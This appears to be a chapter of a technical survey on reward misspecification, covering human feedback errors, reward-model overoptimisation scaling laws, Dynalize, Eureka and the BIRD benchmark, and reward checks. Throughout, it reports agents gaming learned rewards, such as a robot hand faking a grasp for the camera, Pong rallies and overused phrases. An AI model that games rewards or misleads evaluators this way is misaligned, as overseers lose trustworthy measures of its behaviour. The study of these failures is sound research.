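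### When people misunderstand the situation

Mistakes aren't random if they come from a false belief. The cyclist may take the canal because she wrongly thinks the road is closed. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial with 211 participants, mostly students, to test how much such beliefs affect feedback.

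Participants helped plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. They saw the map with either a grassy or an icy background. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery near the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan. Participants rated how likely she was to slip, then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, correcting a route, and placing obstacles to stop the elf's plan.

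The instructions changed people's feedback by about one standard deviation on either background. Those who heard that the ground was slippery favoured routes further from the holes. Part of this change could be explained statistically by their ratings of the danger:

| Background | Change linked to the danger rating | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
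| Ice | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The remaining change may reflect beliefs that a single rating didn't capture. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, although the instructions only described the ground, without recommending a route. The results didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not avoid the problem.

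Shaheen and colleagues didn't train an agent on this feedback, but doing so could teach it the wrong reward. Suppose a route past three dangerous-looking tiles is four steps shorter than a safe one, and each step lowers the reward by 1. If the ground is stable but a person thinks it is slippery, she will choose the longer route. An algorithm that assumes she understands the ground will infer that she dislikes those tiles, and the agent it trains will take four unnecessary steps.

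The opposite mistake, thinking slippery ground is stable, is more serious. In the trial's slippery version, each tile beside a hole had a one in three chance of making the elf slip, so passing three of them meant a 70% chance of falling. A person who thinks the ground is stable will choose the short route. The algorithm will infer that she accepts that risk to save four steps, and therefore that her penalty for falling is at most about 6, whereas the trial's actual penalty was 100.

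A robot that keeps learning from the person can make the same error if her false belief persists. A cautious person may stop the robot before it can show her that the ground is safe.

An algorithm can instead try to infer people's beliefs along with their goals. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) did this for people playing a game with unintuitive physics. The algorithm looked for physics under which their play would have made more sense, and found that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Translating their intentions into the real physics helped them succeed more often and crash less. However, inferring both goals and beliefs requires some independent evidence about one of them, because a strange choice could come from an unusual goal or a mistaken belief.

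Another approach is to change how people answer. The Bradley–Terry method assumes people add up the reward within each clip, but they may judge the quality of the decisions instead. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) studied whether researchers can get people to express preferences the way the algorithm assumes.

People can also misjudge what they see. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a simulated robot hand learned to move between a ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The reward model could correctly predict what people would choose and still reward the wrong behaviour.

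### What happens when the feedback stops?

Even if people's answers are perfect, the reward model learns only from the behaviour they see. Training then changes the agent's behaviour, so the agent reaches situations the comparisons never covered.

Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned from the resulting reward model to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely by repeating the same sequence of shots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, likewise found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. When people kept comparing new clips, they could mark down an exploit soon after it appeared.

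A frozen reward model can be good enough if it captures the task. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) froze reward models after an early stage of training and let the agents continue training. This worked in environments where the early data was sufficient, but in Absent Supervisor, the gridworld with the penalised shortcut, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

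### How far can the optimiser go?

Gao and colleagues measured this for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels, then optimised a language model against each one. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

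One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With best-of-n sampling, the proxy chose these answers:

| Number of samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

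The proxy scored the right answer highest among ten samples, but among a hundred it scored a wrong answer higher. In the last row, the gold model itself scored a pothole above a sponge, which shows a limitation of the experiment. The study measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model, but not the gold model's own errors about what people want.

Individual questions are erratic like this one, but the averages follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score is approximately

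gain = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the one for human choices. (The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) To find the peak, set the derivative to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, which gives d = exp(α/β − 1).

At that point the bracket in the formula equals β, so the largest gain is β × exp(α/β − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times as far from the start. In terms of KL divergence, that is about 7.4 times as much as at the peak. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

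| KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 256 | 16 | −1.74 |

For best-of-n sampling, the fitted curve is d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using at most 1,000 samples per question, then checked that it still held at 60,000.

They attribute most of the eventual fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length, and keep doing so long after extra length has stopped helping.

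**Larger reward models** could withstand more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell. In the example above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 20 to 41 and increases the largest gain by a quarter.

**More comparisons** also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

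**A larger policy** did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one when Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started better and had less to gain, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, by contrast, larger networks found a harmful strategy that smaller ones missed. Two policy sizes are too few to rule out a similar shift, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

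A KL penalty had much the same effect on the true reward (the gold score) as stopping training early. At the same KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. This result may depend on the training settings.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues provide one. Their limit of σ√(2K), for a policy within K nats of its start, is part of a larger formula. If the proxy comes from M comparisons, the gain is at most

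σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is again the standard deviation of the true rewards and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. A designer should therefore increase K only until it matches the logarithm. Suppose p is 1%. With 600 comparisons, the useful limit is about 2.6 nats and the gain is at most 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, these figures rise to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ, so 500 times as much data doesn't even double the possible gain.

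Tests of the predicted dependence on data used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in proportion to √(log M), which fitted far better than M or √M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation to reinforcement learning, and did not include full policy training or human preferences.

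The theory also helps to explain why true reward falls in practice. Suppose a proxy scored every answer at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Answers that the comparisons gave no information about would get an average score, and harder optimisation would stop helping but would do no harm on average. Real reward models, however, sometimes give unfamiliar answers very high scores. Limited data caps the gain, but true reward falls because of these overconfident scores.

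Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. Direct preference optimisation and similar methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, so the model's own probabilities imply a reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on writing summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point, and Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results well. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, the models did best after only a quarter of the training data. Larger models suffered less, which fits the earlier finding about larger reward models, because here one network is both the policy and the reward model.

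### Why a low average error isn't enough

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that weren't in its training data. A good result shows that the model is accurate on behaviour like that in the test, but optimisation selects for whatever behaviour scores highest, however rare it was in the test.

Suppose 1% of the clips used to train the boat's reward model show circling. The model gives idling and racing their correct values of 0 and 2, but gives circling 4 instead of 0. Its average error is only 0.04, yet a boat that optimises it will circle constantly and earn no true reward. To rule this out, the average error would have to be below 0.02, because circling scores higher than racing only if the model overrates it by more than 2. If one clip in a million showed circling, the average error would have to be below 0.000002.

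*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a post on work by Fluri and colleagues, reports that a worst-case guarantee of safety is impossible in many reasonable settings, across many ways of learning the reward and optimising the policy. A reward model with a small average error therefore isn't guaranteed to be safe to optimise, but the result doesn't show how often optimising such a model fails.

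Real reward models can have large errors on particular kinds of flaw. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, most of which matched in length and style but differed in one serious flaw. Overall, each model preferred the sound answer between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. One that averaged 74% did so only 21% of the time when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats. A policy trained on that model could raise its score by sounding more certain than it should. Size alone didn't solve this, since a 20-billion-parameter model did worse overall than one with 3 billion.

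### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

A reward model that ranks answers perfectly can still train a policy very slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) showed that this can happen when the model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy usually produces. A less accurate model whose scores for those answers differ more can train the policy faster.

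Take three answers with true rewards of 0, 1 and 1.1, which a policy initially gives equally often. An accurate reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.11. An inaccurate one scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, so it gets the best two the wrong way round. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the policy's average true reward becomes:

| Reward model | Before training | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, small differences | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.07 |
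| Inaccurate, large differences | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Training with the inaccurate reward model gives better results under a strong penalty, but the accurate model does better when the penalty is weak. More optimisation can compensate for small differences in reward when the ranking is correct, but not for an incorrect ranking.

In this example, the designer could multiply the accurate model's scores by ten. In practice, the spread of scores also depends on the policy. The same reward model may clearly separate one policy's answers but give another policy's answers nearly identical scores, so a single accuracy figure can't show which reward model will work best for a particular policy. Rafailov and colleagues similarly found that, for methods without a separate reward model, the accuracy of the implied reward had no clear relation to the quality of the summaries among models of the same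 size.

### Correcting the reward during training

If a reward model fails on unfamiliar behaviour, developers can collect new comparisons as the behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much this would help. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

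d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds of retraining, the extra gain is βd log k. This formula also puts the peak k times as far away and multiplies the largest gain by k, so a hundred rounds would make the largest gain a hundred times as big. That can't continue indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues say the formula must fail once the rounds become short enough.

New human comparisons were cheap to collect for Atari games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about 5,000 of them took five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Judging a language model's long answers takes more time and often requires expertise.

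In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to correct the reward. Their method, Dynalize, keeps the original reward model and adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one penalty. A second language model checks every answer against the current list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 for each match. Dynalize drops a penalty when no answer triggers it any more.

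The team trained a model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing stories, and used separate benchmarks to estimate true quality.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

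When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Beginning one reply with "Okay" is harmless, which is probably why comparisons between individual replies failed to discourage it. Dynalize reduced this kind of repetition and gave better results on both tasks, although its scores also fell slightly from their peaks.

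Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred reply avoided all the habits Dynalize had found, added them to the original 30,000, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on it hacked it again, mostly through different habits. They retrained the reward model only once and then froze it, so this result doesn't show that repeated retraining is useless. The Atari agents also went wrong when their reward model was frozen.

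Dynalize can react only to habits that have already appeared, and it detects common ones much more reliably than rare ones. Each check samples two answers to each of 16 prompts, and the method penalises a habit only if it finds it in answers to at least two of those prompts. If a habit appears at random in 10% of answers, a single check has about an 84% chance of meeting this condition. If it appears in 1%, the chance is about 4%, so the method would need about 25 checks on average, or 125 of the 200 training steps. That delay matters little for an overused word, but would be serious if one counselling reply in a hundred gave dangerous advice.

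## Does repeated testing and rewriting produce a sound reward?

Dynalize corrects a reward while the model is still training on it. Most designers instead write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and rewrite the reward before training again. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at the rewards in their published driving papers, and all eight that replied described this iterative reward design.

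Repeatedly testing and rewriting a reward removes errors that a designer can see. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because trial and error had already exposed them. Smaller ones remained. One team reported that its racing cars missed the best line partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train for longer on their final reward than on the ones they tested, which would make the finished agent better optimised than any the designers had watched. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, using a larger network was enough to make a car stop on the ramp instead of merging. Repeated rewriting can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found with the experts they studied.

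### Letting a language model do the rewriting

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write and revise rewards. The model receives a description of a task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed, and writes rewards as short Python programs. Eureka trains a policy on each program, scores the policies with a separate measure called the fitness function, and has the model improve the best program. This is the optimal reward problem of Singh, Lewis and Barto, with a language model proposing the candidate rewards.

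*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BIRD, follows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm has to press a button:

1. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which ran without errors.
2. A standard algorithm trained one policy on each reward for a million steps.
3. The best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.
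4. Eureka kept the reward that had produced the best policy and dropped the other seven.
5. The model saw how each part of that reward, such as the part for reaching the button, had changed during training. It then wrote a revised version.

All eight rewards came from the same model and the same task description, so a designer who asked for only one could have got the 89% reward or the 0% one. The feedback in the last step also matters. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness scores as feedback, average performance on nine robot tasks fell by 28.6%.

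Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. A few were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards but trained much better policies. The comparison used the same fitness function that Eureka had been maximising, so it shows that the search works but not whether the fitness function was right.

Like Go-Explore, the method lets designers state the goal simply, because a sparse record of success or failure is enough to compare finished policies. The search then produces the detailed reward. But a simple measure can leave out a requirement, as it did when Go-Explore's robot threw objects onto the shelf.

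### Which parts of the loop help?

Researchers have published many variations on Eureka, usually reporting better performance. *MLREF* (2026), for example, builds new rewards from a pool of reusable parts and reports gains of 25.2% on locomotion and 6.6% on manipulation over earlier methods. These papers use different models, tasks and amounts of training, which makes it hard to tell which ideas matter.

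BIRD therefore compared six published methods under the same conditions on 21 simulated robot tasks. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained about a tenth as many. REvolve, which keeps several groups of promising rewards instead of a single best one, did best in three of the four task groups. Otherwise, no method was consistently better than another.

The team also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

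- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its conversation.

Tips on reward engineering, repeated judging of the same policy and a larger pool of surviving rewards showed no clear benefit. When Eureka was limited to 16 rewards, results on seven of ten tasks were about the same whether it wrote the rewards all at once or over several rounds. On the other three tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results.

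The team then searched over the loop's own settings, trying 24 configurations on four tasks. The last one beat its starting point by 0.21 in success rate. That configuration and a close variant took the top two places overall, including on tasks the team had not used for tuning.

These results do not show that the rewards were getting closer to the designer's goal. Each environment comes with a hand-written reference reward, which the language model was not given. The team measured how far each round's best reward was from this reference, using a distance that is unaffected by potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of four methods and ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference also did not train better policies. The reference rewards contain shaping of their own, so moving away from them is not necessarily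 a mistake, but the loop was clearly finding rewards that suited the learner rather than recovering the hand-written ones.

### Did the robots do what people wanted?

Two members of the BIRD team watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated whether each policy had completed its task, and for most clips also how natural the behaviour looked. The correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores varied widely:

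| Tasks | Correlation with the score |
|---|---|
| Robot arm handling objects | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies | 0.57 |
| Robot arm caring for a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 |

Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed forward in a way few people would call walking. There were only two raters, both study authors, so finer differences in the ratings mean little.

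Nearly all the other humanoid policies looked unnatural too, so the nine don't show that higher scores made the behaviour worse. Two policies that the team wrote by hand are better evidence about the reward. One hopped facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the learned policies. The team doesn't report what an ordinary walk would score, but the reward combines an upright posture, low effort and a speed of 1 metre per second, so a good walk would probably score well too. If so, the flaw is that the reward barely separates walking from hopping backwards, and optimising it does little to favour either.

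In a more worrying case from the patient-care tasks, a policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored low on the environment's separate measure of human preferences. Someone watching the video might have missed the problem, because force is hard to see.

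### The same problem one level up

In iterative reward design, each policy maximises a candidate reward, and the search looks for the reward whose policy scores highest on a fitness function. This may remove errors in the reward, because the search replaces rewards that train bad policies with rewards that train better ones. But if the fitness function scores a bad policy highly, the search keeps the reward that produced it.

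Suppose that 2% of the rewards a language model writes lead to a policy that exploits an error in the fitness function, and that such a policy outscores every policy that does the task properly. A round of eight rewards then has a 15% chance of including at least one such reward. The chance rises to 55% for a search over 40 rewards and 80% for a search over 80, the number in an original Eureka run. Later rounds then refine the highest-scoring reward. In CoastRunners, a language model might well propose a reward for race progress alone in the first round. If the fitness function were the game's score, the loop would discard that reward because circling scores higher than racing.

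Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want. In one experiment, they replaced it with a person who described in words what was wrong with a humanoid's running. With the new policy, the humanoid ran a little slower but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the policy from the original search. The person's feedback added a requirement that the speed measurement left out.

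In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) give that role to a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. The model breaks the instructions into steps, assesses each trained policy's behaviour and explains which steps went wrong. In their main example, a humanoid should walk up to a package, put both hands on it and push it to a target. Eureka's humanoid threw the package. The humanoid trained with their method at first leaned on the package with its torso, which achieved full task success but an alignment score of only 0.30 out of 1. The model identified the weak hand contact, and the next version of the reward gave credit for forward motion only while both hands touched the package. Alignment eventually rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

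Measuring success alone could not have distinguished these versions, so the judge did catch a flaw. However, another model, GPT-4.1, produced the alignment scores, and it may miss some of the same flaws as the judge. BIRD included the same method among its six, and people found none of them consistently successful and natural on the humanoid or patient-care tasks.

The BIRD team also compared a model judge's ratings with the benchmark scores. The two differed most for high-scoring policies, by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' average difference stayed near 0.23. Some of this disagreement may be justified, since the benchmark overrates flailing. But the judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered, which the team found only when people looked at the clips.

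### Finding situations where the reward fails

A designer can also look for errors in situations the loop has never tested. He and Dragan's method chooses the situation in which the designer's answer would be most informative. Suppose two possible rewards both fit everything the designer has said so far. Testing on a particular road is useful only if the two rewards lead to different driving there, because then at least one of them is wrong and the current reward has a fair chance of misbehaving.

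In tests with simulated designers, whose true reward was known, the current reward did worse in the situations this method chose than in random or crowded ones. The designers had usually dealt with crowded roads already, even though these look like a harder test.

He and Dragan also used seven automatic checks for faults such as collisions and leaving the road. Some of the situations that the robotics experts rated as the clearest failures passed all seven, including several in which the car narrowly avoided a collision. A search for broken rules would have missed these cases, but an expert watching the car could see that something was wrong and change the reward. This is direct evidence that the method can catch misspecification, though only in a simplified driving task with six features.

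### Checking a reward before training

Some errors are visible in the numbers, before anyone trains an agent. Knox and colleagues list eight such checks, including the comparison between a parked car and one that crashes halfway. Another check works out how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose a successful trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing halfway −50. Driving is exactly as good as staying parked when the probability p of success satisfies

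10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6.

The reward therefore favours driving even if nearly one trip in six ends in a crash. For trips of 10 kilometres, that is about one crash every 55 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues applied this check to nine published rewards. None required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, by their rough estimate. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as such a driver would have been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. The check needs only a few sums and a judgement about acceptable risk, and it found errors in rewards that had already been through trial and error.

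Automatic checks of this kind can be too easy to pass. In part of its search over settings, the BIRD team used a check that would reject any reward under which a random policy scored higher than an expert one. All of the approximately 600 rewards checked passed.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such comparisons into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares examples of behaviour in pairs, and the coefficient measures how often the reward agrees. It is a form of Kendall's tau. If P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree, then without ties it is

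(P − Q) / (P + Q).

With the returns above, a 90% chance of a successful trip and a 10% chance of a crash give an average return of 4, so the reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, while a cautious person would rank it below. If the reward and the person agree on the other five pairs, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient when the behaviours share a starting point and run indefinitely. Unlike the distance that the BIRD team used, the coefficient doesn't require a reference reward.

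Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. With the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained better policies 93% of the time, compared with 65% when they saw only the rewards. They also rated the work less demanding with the coefficient, at 1.96 instead of 3.19 on a seven-point scale. But the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the task's own score, so the study could not have revealed an error in that score.

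A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's judgements. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft. All of them saw which clips an expert preferred and the return their reward gave each clip, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain. The coefficient reduced reported workload by 30%, but practitioners who saw it still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

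Here the coefficient helped people write a reward that matched judgements already available to them. The expert was one of the authors. The study also assumed that the eight features were enough to describe a good landing, so it did not test whether the coefficient can expose a missing feature.

The coefficient also depends on which behaviours people compare. If they compare only clips of the boat idling and racing, the flawed reward gets a perfect score of 1 because it ranks the two correctly. Adding a clip of the boat circling lowers the score to 0, because the reward ranks racing and circling in the wrong order and the designer rates idling and circling equally. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied clips from agents partly trained on different rewards. Those clips would reveal the flaw in the boat's reward if one of the agents had already found the lagoon.
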